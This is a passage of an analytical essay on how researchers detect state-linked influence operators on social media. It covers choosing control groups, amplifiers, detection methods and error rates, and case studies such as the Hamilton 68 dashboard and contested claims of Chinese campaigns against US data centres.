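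Real operators may be much rarer than in this example, which would lower the precision further. Smith and colleagues point out that the 50,230 operator accounts Twitter had disclosed were only about 0.02 percent of its monthly users. But operators could make up a far larger share of a conversation they have chosen to target.

The control datasets cannot show how common operators really were, because the operators' share of accounts depends on how many controls the hashtag search returned. In the data from Seckin and colleagues, operators make up 39 percent of the accounts in a campaign attributed to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but less than 0.1 percent in one of the Russian campaigns.

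Missed operators also distort the score. Suppose the platform has found only 3,000 of the 5,000 operators, and the other 2,000 are among the controls. If the detector flags 80 percent of both the found and the missed operators, 1,600 correct alarms count as false positives, and its precision appears to be 8.6 percent when it is 14.3 percent. If the missed operators are more careful and the detector flags only 30 percent of them, researchers will report that it catches 80 percent of operators when it catches 60 percent. Because these errors can make a detector look better or worse than it is, researchers cannot get a conservative estimate just by subtracting a few points from the score.

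### Why removing the amplifiers does not help

Taking the amplifiers out of the control group makes a detector's test too easy, because it removes the people the detector is most likely to wrongly flag. In a test on 5,000 operators and 5,000 amplifiers, the invented detector would raise 750 false alarms, and 84 percent of the accounts it flagged would be operators. With 5,000 bystanders in place of the amplifiers, the same detector would raise 50 false alarms, and 99 percent of the accounts it flagged would be operators.

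Controls without amplifiers would create an artificial difference between operators and everyone else, making the test misleadingly easy. Research on bots has had a similar problem. Hays and colleagues examined popular datasets for detecting automated Twitter accounts, on which the best programs score almost perfectly. On one widely used dataset, a single yes-or-no question classified 98 percent of the accounts correctly. Its human accounts had all tweeted the word "earthquake", because the data came from a project on natural disasters. Programs trained on one dataset did badly on others. Hays and colleagues conclude that the high scores reflected how researchers had collected and labelled the accounts, rather than a basic difference between bots and humans.

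Controls can also make a test too hard. Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted AI-written campaigns into real Telegram data and into a simulation in which language models posted as the channels. A method that compares the meaning of messages found the louder campaigns in the real data. Every detector failed in the simulation because the simulated ordinary posts were about 40 times more alike than real ones.

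Detectors of influence operations also do much better on actors they were trained on. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), detectors reached average F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 when trained and tested on the same actor, but 0.52 to 0.55 when tested on another. Different actors use different methods, so this drop does not show that the controls caused it.

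Luceri and colleagues' detector seems to have done better. Its average precision was 0.96 when it looked for operators within one country's data, and the controls presumably included amplifiers, since they had used the operators' hashtags. But the researchers did not report how often it flagged amplifiers in particular. The controls' short records may also have helped the detector. A person with only a few dozen tweets on file is unlikely to have repeated the operators' links and retweets often enough to resemble them, but the same person's full history might look far more suspicious.

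Researchers cannot remove every amplifier from the control group. They can see who retweeted an operator, but not who heard a claim from a friend and repeated it in their own words. Removing only the retweeters would also skew the controls. People who retweeted the IRA tended to tweet a lot, so the remaining accounts would tweet less than people in the real conversation did, and would probably be less partisan.

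### Different questions need different controls

Someone who builds a detector for operators should test it on the kinds of accounts it will be used on, in realistic proportions. The test should include amplifiers and boosted accounts, even if the operation has influenced them, because a person who picked up a slogan from @TEN_GOP is still not an operator. Vargas and colleagues included legislators among their controls for much the same reason.

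To describe the operators' tactics, researchers need to find what the operators did that the people around them did not. The 30.5-point gap in the slogan example is correct for this purpose, because it measures how much more the operators used the slogan than the other people in the conversation did. A comparison with bystanders alone would attribute to the operators habits that a whole community shared, such as using the hashtag #PJNET.

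Leaving ordinary accounts out can be even worse. Earlier studies had suggested that different states coordinated their operations, but Iannucci and colleagues cite 2025 work by Pantè and others in which the statistical evidence for this disappeared once the researchers included organic controls. Including amplifiers also complicates the comparison, because if the operators introduced a tactic and their followers copied it, both groups will use it, and the researcher has to find out who used it first.

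To estimate an operation's effect, researchers need to know what ordinary people would have done without it, so they exclude the operators from the comparison. In the slogan example, they would compare the 20 percent for exposed people with the 5 percent for unexposed people. The difference is the operation's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike.

Aronow and colleagues explain how to make such a comparison in an experiment. Researchers first group people by whether they received the treatment, had a friend who did, both or neither. Well-connected people are more likely to have a treated friend, so the researchers correct for each person's chance of ending up in each group. They can calculate those chances because they assigned the treatment at random. The results may still be biased if the researchers assume that only friends matter when friends of friends do too.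 The IRA did not choose its targets at random, so nobody can calculate the equivalent chances for its audience.

Smith and colleagues used a statistical model instead. For each account *j* that discussed the allegations against Macron, they defined its impact as

*ζ*ⱼ = the average over all accounts *i* of [*Y*ᵢ(*j* spreads the story) − *Y*ᵢ(*j* does not)]

where *Y*ᵢ is the number of tweets that account *i* would post about the story. Only one of the two situations ever happens, so they estimated the other from who retweeted whom, how popular each account was and which community it belonged to. In the English-language discussion, the IRA persona Pamela_Moore13 scored 1.65. Another account that had tweeted about the story slightly more often scored 0.41.

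These estimates depend on the model including everything that makes connected people behave alike. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains that if researchers observe two connected people at a single moment, they cannot tell who influenced whom, or whether something unobserved influenced both. Tweet timestamps help establish who posted first, but two people who read the same news may still post one after the other without any influence between them.

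Bowers, Fredrickson and Panagopoulos (2012) are more optimistic. In *Reasoning about Interference Between Units*, they argue that researchers can write down a theory of how interference spreads and test it, instead of assuming there is none. On this view, how a message reached and changed amplifiers is much of what a study of influence should explain, so researchers shouldn't treat them as contamination in the control group. But the proposed methods are for experiments, in which researchers decide who gets the treatment.

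### What a platform's attribution settles

These complications may seem unnecessary if the platform has already identified the operators. Whether someone posts for an operation depends on who controls the account, and the company is in the best position to know that. On this view, unwitting amplifiers belong in the control group with other ordinary users, and a detector that flags them makes an error.

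Even a close resemblance to an operator is no reason to call an amplifier one. Researchers who drop the distinction end up measuring something other than whether an account is an operator. The accounts that Smith and colleagues identified as both influential and similar to known operators included two real people, one of them a writer for Sputnik. The researchers present this as a strength because they wanted to alert platforms and the public to influential accounts that spread an operation's stories. But for a tool meant to find covert operators, an account that a real person runs openly on their own behalf would be a false positive.

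The attribution does not solve the other problems, because it cannot show which controls are undiscovered operators, what an amplifier would have posted without the operation, or how many followers a boosted account would have gained on its own. Some people are hard to classify even with full access to the login records. The Peace Data freelancers, for example, wrote for an operation under their own names. The records also would not have connected the man who took $100 to post a video with the people who paid him.

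Starbird and colleagues question whether individual accounts are the right thing to judge. They suggest that platforms could instead judge the strategic intent of a whole campaign, which would suit cases like the White Helmets, where sincere people did most of the work. They acknowledge that a platform would then have to hide or remove posts by sincere activists. The approach would not give researchers a control group either, because people who shared the campaign's message in good faith would count as part of the campaign, along with those paid to spread it.

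## Better ways to compare operators with everyone else

The easiest improvement is to report a detector's errors separately for each kind of ordinary account. In the example of a million accounts, the detector wrongly flagged 15 percent of amplifiers and 1 percent of bystanders. The average for everyone who is not an operator is 2.4 percent, which is far too low for amplifiers and too high for bystanders.

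### Several control groups

A study of the IRA might use four control groups: random Americans, people who used the IRA's hashtags, people who retweeted the IRA, and members of organised campaigns such as PJNET. The researchers would name each group and collect the same number of posts per account from the same dates. A detector that rarely flagged random Americans but flagged half of PJNET would be detecting organised campaigning rather than operators.

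Amplifiers are hard to find because when Twitter removed an operator's tweets, other people's retweets of them disappeared too. In *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes*, Kong, Calderon and colleagues (2022) used the ID numbers of tweets that operators had posted or retweeted to search an archived 1 percent sample of Twitter for other accounts that had retweeted them. From these, they drew 10,000 accounts that Twitter had not removed and whose follower counts resembled the operators'.

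This group contains many more amplifiers than a hashtag search would find, but it also includes people who shared an ordinary user's tweet that the operators also shared. Researchers could separate these people from the amplifiers and report an error rate for each group, but the smaller groups would make the results less certain. If a detector flags none of 100 amplifiers, its true error rate for amplifiers could still be about 3 percent.

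Antonakaki and Ioannidis similarly labelled Telegram channels by political perspective, such as pro-Russian, Israeli, or Palestinian and Arab. They found that a detector based on the meaning of messages raised false alarms more often for some perspectives than for others. A platform that looked only at the average false alarm rate could penalise one side of a conflict without noticing.

### Graded labels

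Researchers can also replace the two labels "operator" and "control" with several, each tied to the evidence it needs:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operator | The platform's attribution |
| Recruited contributor | Payment records, private messages or an admission |
| Amplifier | Shares of the operation's posts, with no sign that the person knew the source |
| Boosted account | Operators' retweets or promotion of the account |
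| Bystander | Posts on the subject, but none of the above |

Because these labels can overlap, they work better when recorded separately than when ranked on a scale. Researchers would also measure each account's exposure, for example by counting how many of the operation's posts had been shared by the accounts it follows. They could then separate bystanders who had probably seen hundreds of the posts from those who had seen none, and estimate how much the operation had already affected the control group.

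A Turkish operation shows what can be missed when accounts are labelled only as operators or ordinary users. In 2013 the governing party, the AKP, recruited and trained about 6,000 young members to post in its support. In 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts linked to the party, and Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, looked for their successors. They picked 13 live accounts that resembled the removed ones and had interacted with them, then collected the accounts that followed or were followed by any of the 13. They kept 7,973 of these, all created since the start of 2020. By December 2021 Twitter had suspended 2,454 of them.

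Merhi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the removed accounts from random Turkish-language users. It classed 79 percent of the suspended accounts that had tweeted as state-linked, which they took as evidence that the operation was continuing. But it also classed 77 percent of the active accounts that Twitter had not suspended (4,181 of 5,409) as state-linked. Twitter may have missed thousands of operators, or the classifier may have been detecting enthusiasm for the AKP. Comparing operators with random Turkish-language users did not train it to separate them from sincere party supporters, and the researchers themselves call the two "incredibly difficult" to tell apart.

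Some of the accounts, which called themselves "national accounts", invited others to join in and posted lists of users for their followers to follow. One of their hashtags appeared 54,526 times in the live data. Merhi and colleagues suspect that the operation used these accounts to draw in ordinary citizens. A citizen who shared the hashtag and gained followers from a list would be both an amplifier and a boosted account, and might also be a recruit if a party organiser had asked them to take part.

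Graded labels take more work, and researchers will often have to mark "recruited" as unknown. Recent detectors still tend to use two categories. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) gives a language model written descriptions of operators and control accounts. In these descriptions, controls discuss similar topics "without endorsing or participating in an orchestrated state agenda". Someone who shared @TEN_GOP's posts in good faith fits neither description, because they endorsed the message but did not work for the IRA.

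### Baselines from before the operators arrived

If researchers have data from before an operation began, they can compare a community with its own past instead of with other people. Warren and colleagues did this over a few weeks for each story about Zelenskyy. A study of Black Lives Matter could use a longer period, because the IRA first tweeted the hashtag about 18 months after the movement began.

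Most of those 18 months were quiet, however. Activists created #BlackLivesMatter in July 2013, but people rarely used it until after the summer of 2014, according to *Beyond the Hashtags* (2017), which analysed 40.8 million tweets from 2014 and 2015. The hashtag came to stand for a movement only in the months after the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. That leaves a few months of busy conversation before the IRA arrived, when the conversation was changing quickly anyway.

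Researchers can allow for such changes by also following a similar conversation that the operators did not join. They then calculate

effect = (*T*after − *T*before) − (*C*after − *C*before)

where *T* is the targeted conversation and *C* the comparison. Suppose a slogan's share of posts rises from 5 to 12 percent in the targeted conversation and from 5 to 9 percent in the other. The estimated effect is 7 − 4 = 3 percentage points. This is right only if the two conversations would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also requires a comparable subject that the IRA left alone, and the IRA posted about most of the divisive subjects in American politics.

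Gallacher and Heerdink (2019), in *Measuring the Effect of Russian Internet Research Agency Information Operations*, had no baseline from before the IRA arrived. Their Black Lives Matter tweets began on 29 January 2016, about a year too late. Only 55 percent of the collection's 17.3 million tweets were still available when they downloaded it. They used retweets to measure how sharply users divided into two camps each day, and tested whether more IRA posts over one to seven days were followed by more division over the next one to 20 days.

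The division did increase, but according to EU vs Disinfo's summary of the study, the effect appeared mainly 3 to 10 days after the IRA's activity and then faded to the initial level. By 2016, that initial level already reflected any effect of the IRA's activity in the previous year, so the study could not detect a lasting change. A police shooting could also have both prompted the IRA to post and driven the two camps further apart over the following week, without the IRA's help.

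Reddit offered a better opportunity because it had left the IRA's posts visible, which let Gallacher and Heerdink examine how an existing discussion changed once an IRA account commented. They found measurable changes in the quality of the next 25 to 100 posts, including less recognition of other points of view. But the operators chose which discussions to join, and may have picked ones that were already getting worse.

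### Treating the controls as unknown

The methods so far do not deal with operators the platform missed. One answer comes from *positive-unlabelled learning*, a branch of machine learning in which the training data contain confirmed positive examples and others whose status is unknown. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, where a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may have undiagnosed diabetes.

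Here the accounts on the platform's list are the positive examples, and every control is unknown. Researchers train an ordinary classifier to estimate how likely an account is to be on the list. An account gets there only if it is an operator and the platform has caught it. If the platform catches a fraction *c* of all operators, whatever they are like, then

Pr(listed | *x*) = *c* × Pr(operator | *x*)

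where *x* stands for everything the classifier knows about the account. Dividing by *c* gives the probability the researchers want:

Pr(operator | *x*) = Pr(listed | *x*) / *c*

Suppose the platform has caught 60 percent of operators, and the classifier gives each of 100 similar accounts a 30 percent chance of being listed. About 30 of them will be on the list. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives 0.5, so about 50 are operators. The roughly 20 operators the platform hasn't caught are among the 70 unlisted accounts. A conventional test would treat all 70 as innocent and count flagging any of those 20 as a mistake.

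The correction divides every score by the same number, so the accounts' ranking stays the same. It does change how many of the top accounts researchers should expect to be operators and how they judge the detector's apparent errors.

Nobody knows *c*, however. If the platform had caught only 30 percent of operators, the same calculation would count all 100 accounts as operators. Bekker and Davis explain that estimating *c* from the data requires further assumptions. The simple formula also assumes that the listed and unlisted accounts come from a single sample of the population. Researchers collected the controls in the hashtag datasets separately, so those datasets would need a different conversion.

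Platforms also probably catch some kinds of operator more often than others. Suppose they catch 60 percent of operators overall but only 20 percent of the careful ones. If a careful-looking account has a 10 percent chance of being listed, the formula with *c* = 0.6 puts its chance of being an operator at 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 percent. The correct figure is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50 percent. Researchers can use a different catch rate for each kind of account if they understand how the platform finds operators, but outsiders usually don't.

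*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compares confirmed illicit massage businesses with unknown ones, some of which may also be illicit. It trains many classifiers, each treating a different random sample of the unknown businesses as legitimate, and averages their scores. Hidden illicit businesses should score consistently high because they behave like the confirmed ones. Researchers on influence operations face the same problem. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), which identified 1,248 suspected Russian accounts on Reddit, acknowledges that its "legitimate" training accounts might include operators.

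An ensemble like this would also give high scores to devoted amplifiers, because they behave like the confirmed operators. Positive-unlabelled learning allows for undiscovered operators among the controls, but it can't distinguish them from these amplifiers, so someone still has to investigate the accounts it ranks highly.

### Coordination networks

Another approach looks for accounts that act alike, and needs no control group to do so, although researchers still need one to measure its errors. In their 2023 study, Luceri and colleagues built a network in four steps:

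1. They recorded which items each account had shared, such as links or retweets.
2. They gave rare items more weight, because two accounts that share an obscure link have more in common than two that share a front-page story.
3. They calculated how similar each pair of accounts was and connected similar accounts with a link of that strength.
4. They removed weak links or poorly connected accounts, and treated those that remained as coordinated.

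The similarity measure is the cosine. If all items have equal weight, it is the number of items two accounts have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. In this invented example, an operator has shared four links:

| Compared with | Links shared by the other account | In common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless operator | 4 | 3 | 3/√16 = 0.75 |
| A devoted fan | 5 | 3 | 3/√20 = 0.67 |
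| An operator who adds unrelated links | 12 | 3 | 3/√48 = 0.43 |

A threshold of 0.7 doesn't flag the fan, but it misses the operator who added unrelated links. A threshold of 0.4 flags both operators and the fan. No threshold can flag both operators without the fan, because the fan's similarity score lies between theirs.

Researchers face the same choice with real operations. Earlier studies of shared retweets had kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of links, to protect ordinary users. When Luceri and colleagues tested that rule on known operations, its average AUC was 0.55. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen operator above a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Keeping the strongest 20 percent of links raised the average to 0.69. But the researchers chose that threshold using Twitter's list, which someone looking for an unknown operation would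 not have.

Keeping accounts with connections to many other well-connected accounts gave better results than keeping those with one very strong link. On average, it raised precision by 0.42 with about the same recall. Because operations differ, it also helped to combine five kinds of behaviour in one network. The network of fast retweets included 71 percent of Cuban operators but only 11 percent of those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, while the combined network included at least 84 percent for every country. A classifier built on the combined network and applied to all the countries together had a precision of 0.95 but missed three in ten operators (a recall of 0.70).

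Organised groups of sincere activists can also be well connected, so this method needs to be tested on groups such as PJNET. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) reports that most earlier work assumed coordinated accounts made up a much larger share of a conversation than they usually do.

Language models have made some of these connections between accounts easy to avoid. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis added AI-written campaigns to real Telegram data, detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaigns reworded their messages, spread out their posts or dropped the links.

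### The audience's reaction

Operators can rewrite their posts, but they have less control over how people respond. Kong and colleagues tried to identify operators from the timing of retweets alone. They started from the Hawkes process, a model in which each retweet temporarily makes further retweets more likely:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here *λ*(*t*) is the rate of retweets at time *t*, *μ* is a background rate, and *φ* is the increase caused by an earlier retweet at time *t*ᵢ, which fades over time. The researchers replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learned the pattern from data. They also used information about retweets missing from their sample. If one recorded retweet shows a running total of 10 and the next shows 15, four others must have happened in between.

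The model sorted users into Russian, Iranian and Saudi operators and organic accounts with an average F1 score of 0.987. The organic accounts had all retweeted something that operators had posted or retweeted, so they were more demanding controls than random users. But the researchers trained the model on half the data and tested it on the other half, with the same three countries in both. They did not test it on an unfamiliar operation.

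The audience's reaction probably doesn't explain the score either. The data contain fewer than 1.2 recorded tweets for each original tweet, so there are few reactions whose timing could be measured, and leaving out the counts of missing retweets lowered the score only to 0.985. Twitter had released the operators' tweets in full, while the researchers had to recover ordinary users' activity from the 1 percent sample, and the model may have picked up some of that difference.

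Even with complete data, this method has difficulty with amplifiers and boosted accounts. It describes each user by all the retweet chains they took part in, so a fan who mainly retweets operators has much the same record as the operators. When an operation boosts someone, the operation's retweets are counted as part of that person's audience reaction.

### Working hours

Fans may copy an operator's words but post at different times. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (November 2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Twitter data, using only the times of an account's actions and whether each was a post, a reply or a repost. They then applied the models to the IRA's accounts on Reddit, without giving them any labelled Reddit accounts, and got an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94. Detectors that relied on content fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 when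 they moved from Twitter to Reddit.

Most of the signal that carried over came from the time of day. This could help separate operators from amplifiers, because an American who retweets a persona run from St Petersburg probably does so during American waking hours. The study doesn't show whether timing can separate them, since all the controls belong to one "organic" group. The method would probably miss a freelancer in Ohio working for the operation, and it would be much less useful in Turkey, where the operators and their audience share a time zone.

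How much an account posts is a misleading clue to whether an operator runs it. In the Twitter data, the IRA's accounts average about 2,500 recorded actions each and the controls about 117. On Reddit, the IRA's accounts average about 111 and the controls more than 6,000. A detector that learned from the Twitter data that operators post more than other people would be wrong on Reddit, so Tian and Rizoiu chose Reddit controls that had posted about as much as the IRA's accounts.

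Their test used a new platform, but their Twitter data included the IRA, so it does not show how well the method would find an unfamiliar operation there. The models separated every operation in the study from organic accounts, with AUCs of 0.96 or more, but a model trained on one operation sometimes ranked another operation above it. Regular work shifts may reveal that an account belongs to an organised workplace without showing which one.

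*Beyond Content* (2026), which also classifies accounts by their behaviour, reports consistently misclassifying a small number of them. It suggests that some operators closely imitate ordinary users, perhaps because they keep separate profiles for cover and for work. It recommends testing detectors on simulated hijackings and on operators who mix in harmless activity, and leaves for later research whether detection transfers to other platforms.

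### Simulated operations

In a simulation, researchers know who everyone is because they created them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model ran versions of 100 real channels, using each one's description and past posts. Another 20 channels, belonging to governments and state media, replayed their real messages. The researchers added campaigns of five to 20 invented channels. Each wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four that pushed a fictional claim, for example that a relief group was diverting aid convoys.

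The simulated ordinary channels could read the campaign's posts, forward them or restate them in their own words. In the simulation, the researchers would know for certain which channels were operators and which were unwitting amplifiers. They could also rerun the same weeks without the campaign to see what the amplifiers would have posted otherwise, which is impossible with real people. Simulating three months took about 29 hours on one high-end processor.

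The daily number of posts about the conflict in the simulated channels had a correlation of 0.86 with the number in the real ones, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, these posts rose to 2.2 times their earlier level in the simulation and to 10.6 times in reality. Half of the simulated messages were about the conflict, compared with about a quarter of the real ones.

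The simulated channels also forwarded the same posts too often. Of the posts that any of them forwarded, 3.2 percent reached at least four channels, compared with 1.1 percent in the real data. An operation tested in this setting would probably gain more amplifiers than a real one. The simulation also leaves out the channels' subscribers, the ordinary readers who might repeat a claim to their friends.

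Antonakaki and Ioannidis also added invented campaigns to real data. This method gives a realistic background but no amplifiers, because real channels cannot react to posts that never appeared on Telegram. Some of those real channels may belong to undiscovered operations, so only the labels on the invented accounts are certain.

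## When real people are taken for operators

Someone whose account gets the wrong label in a research dataset will probably never hear about it, because researchers usually publish totals or anonymised data. The same mistake does more damage in a political argument, where it gives people a reason to ignore what their opponents say.

### The list behind Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68 was a website that tracked about 600 Twitter accounts and showed which hashtags, topics and links they had tweeted most in the previous 48 hours. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group at the American think tank German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017 and described the accounts as linked to Russian influence efforts. The site did not show which accounts it tracked.

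According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the group started from three networks, each containing thousands of accounts:

1. Users at the centre of disinformation campaigns that ran in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik.
2. Users who openly called themselves pro-Russian, and a large network around them that tweeted the same themes.
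3. Accounts that appeared to use automation to promote others in the Russian network, or to benefit from such promotion.

The researchers then scored each account on how much it interacted with the rest of its network and how that compared with its contacts outside the network. A high score meant an account resembled the ones they had started from. They reviewed the final list by hand and estimated it was at least 98 percent accurate, so as many as 12 accounts might not belong on it.

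In that figure, an American who unwittingly amplified RT's themes counted as a correct entry, because the methodology openly included people whom Russian accounts had influenced and who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. The figure therefore does not mean the accounts were almost certainly Russian, though it is easy to misread that way. The list combined operators and amplifiers, and the site showed their tweets as a single stream.

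The site's wording encouraged the misreading. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* points out that the original page headed this part of the dashboard "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". Many reporters took the heading literally. Reason (2023) lists a Politico article titled "The Russian Bots Are Coming" among the favourable coverage.

Twitter could work out which accounts were on the list because the dashboard had to request their tweets through the company's API. Yoel Roth, later Twitter's head of trust and safety, told colleagues about this in an e-mail that InfluenceWatch dates to 3 October 2017. The public learned of it in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter e-mails in the newsletter Racket News. Twitter's staff had found 644 accounts. Only 36 had registered in Russia, and many of those were connected with RT. Staff described most of the rest as "legitimate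 people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Between a fifth and a third were spammy or barely active accounts with little reach, and these were not boosting the real ones. One employee was surprised to find a British satirist the employee followed, and could not remember the satirist ever tweeting about Russia.

The registration figures are weak evidence on their own, because an operator who poses as a Tennessee Republican has good reason not to register in Russia. But Twitter's staff could see far more, and they concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Their conclusion refutes many of the headlines, but not the methodology's narrower claim that the accounts took part in spreading Russian themes, knowingly or not.

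Roth also objected that the dashboard would present conversations among American conservatives as Russian. If most of the accounts belonged to Americans who tweeted about politics all day, their favourite hashtags would show what those Americans cared about, whatever Russia was doing. In its 2023 reply, the Alliance for Securing Democracy said that the most used hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria almost every day, and that the accounts' tweets about Syria and Ukraine linked to RT more than to any other site. The first point is a fair answer to Roth, but the second is weaker because it leaves out the accounts' tweets about American politics.

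The group had tried to correct the press much earlier. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, from early 2018, explained that some of the accounts belonged to real users and that a hashtag on the dashboard did not necessarily owe its success to Russia. One disputed example was #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about government surveillance. Twitter's data later showed that accounts the company linked to foreign operations had mentioned the hashtag more than 5,000 times. The group judged at the time that such accounts probably produced a very small percentage of the activity. Headlines about Russian bots left out the Americans who were already running the campaign when the operators joined it.

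The 2023 reply says the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts", which is hard to reconcile with a manual review of the final list. Perhaps the reviewers only looked for obvious errors, in which case the 98 percent estimate rested mainly on the scores.

The group never named the accounts because it thought it would be unethical to link people publicly to a disinformation campaign if they might not understand their part in it. This spared them harassment but left them unable to dispute being on the list. Twitter's employees wrote that these people needed to know how the dashboard had labelled them. Roth proposed an ultimatum demanding that the group release the list, but colleagues advised against a public fight. Twitter instead warned some reporters off the record.

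Most people on the list seem to have first heard about it from Taibbi, more than five years later. A 73-year-old in Florida asked how they could be a Russian bot. Sonia Monsour, who grew up during Lebanon's civil war, remembered her father advising her to get rid of leftist books so that nobody could hold her beliefs against her. The group replied that some of the people Taibbi identified had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state accounts often retweeted, but that this did not make them witting agents.

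Taibbi calls the dashboard a scam and a form of McCarthyism. The e-mails support the complaint that it misled the public about ordinary Americans, but they do not show that its makers intended to. The article reports anger and distress but gives no example of anyone who lost a job or an account because of the list. The clearer harm was to public debate, because news stories attributed real people's arguments to Russia. The Alliance for Securing Democracy closed the dashboard in December 2018. Its successor tracks only accounts openly connected to a government.

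### Opponents of data centres

In 2026, Americans who opposed new data centres came under similar suspicion, and this time the accusers named people. On 5 May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described the theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind the opposition. OpenAI did not publish any evidence of a covert Chinese campaign on the subject until more than a month later.

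That same month, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, said on Fox News that a team had examined IP addresses and found "two cells" working for the Chinese government. He identified them as Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit group, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates, and named several current and former employees. Normally, only the platforms can see the IP addresses behind social media accounts. O'Leary had also spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a report by NPR, found from the non-profit's tax documents that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years of the past decade. O'Leary later admitted to having "no evidence", according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign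 Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026), and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

A covert Chinese campaign did exist. On 10 June OpenAI announced it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. The group whose work reports described plans for lifelike personas had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips about an electricity auction held by PJM, an American grid operator. Fake accounts on X then posted them with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and was connected to accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

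OpenAI found no meaningful breakout from either campaign and put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the operators had tried to interfere in an existing debate.

X made its announcement on 27 August. Of the roughly 200,000 accounts in the suspected Chinese bot farm, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. X said these posts "could" manipulate a legitimate debate, but it did not say that they had or how many people had seen them.

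Darren Linvill searched a Clemson University archive of data from suspended accounts for #capacityauction, one of the hashtags visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, each of which had posted two or three times before X suspended it. One hashtag may not have led to all 200 accounts, but these posts can hardly explain a nationwide movement.

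According to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report. The hashtag also appears in both disclosures. X was probably describing at least part of the campaign that OpenAI had exposed in June, so its announcement is not evidence of a second operation on the same subject.

Some politicians and investors nevertheless drew much larger conclusions. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, who said foreign adversaries were using American platforms to divide Americans and that this "has been working". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, said that negative feelings about data centres had started with China. The Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, mocked the idea that the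 movement was organic. Yet Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, one of the theory's main promoters, told the outlet that Beijing was using bots, propaganda outlets and political allies to magnify anger in "what is otherwise an organic opposition movement".

Opinion polls fit a domestic movement better. In May, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Fortune (2026) reports opposition among 75 percent of Democrats and about 63 percent of Republicans in that poll. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, cited in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), found 61 percent opposed to new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March. The increase came after Linvill's 90 posts from January.

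Polls cannot show where each person's opinion came from, and other foreign actors did post about data centres. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, found critical material in a Chinese state newspaper and in a video from a covert Russian operation. Linvill could not rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers. But the evidence for a large campaign is thin. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said Americans were leading the online conversation. Graphika had by then followed the opposition on several platforms for a year.

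Industry groups often relied on where an account was based. For Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), they supplied examples of posts from South Asia, Africa and Poland, and a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh with 44,000 followers. None of this connects the posts to the Chinese government. Sadek says such Bangladeshi pages may exist only to make money. Two of the posts also repeated what American news had reported or a well-known executive had predicted.

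OpenAI and X both have a financial interest in this dispute. OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, and in its report it calls them a foundation of American technological leadership. The second campaign also attacked the company directly. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI business depends on data centres too. OpenAI's interest does not make its findings false, though it may have affected the wording. Its conclusion that the campaign failed is more credible because a dramatic success would have suited the company better. But OpenAI wrote that operators "claimed" data centres were raising household bills, while TechSpot cites Bloomberg's finding that electricity prices had risen by up to 267 percent in areas near data centres. Other things also affect prices, but residents who make the same complaint are not obviously wrong.

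### A chart of web crawlers

In October 2026, a rumour about Yandex led people to mistake voters for operators based on a different kind of evidence. Ukrainian drones struck three of the company's data centres between 7 and 11 October, and posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts posing as supporters of the AfD, Trump and Reform UK had gone quiet. Graphika counted 6.3 million views for six of the most widely shared posts.

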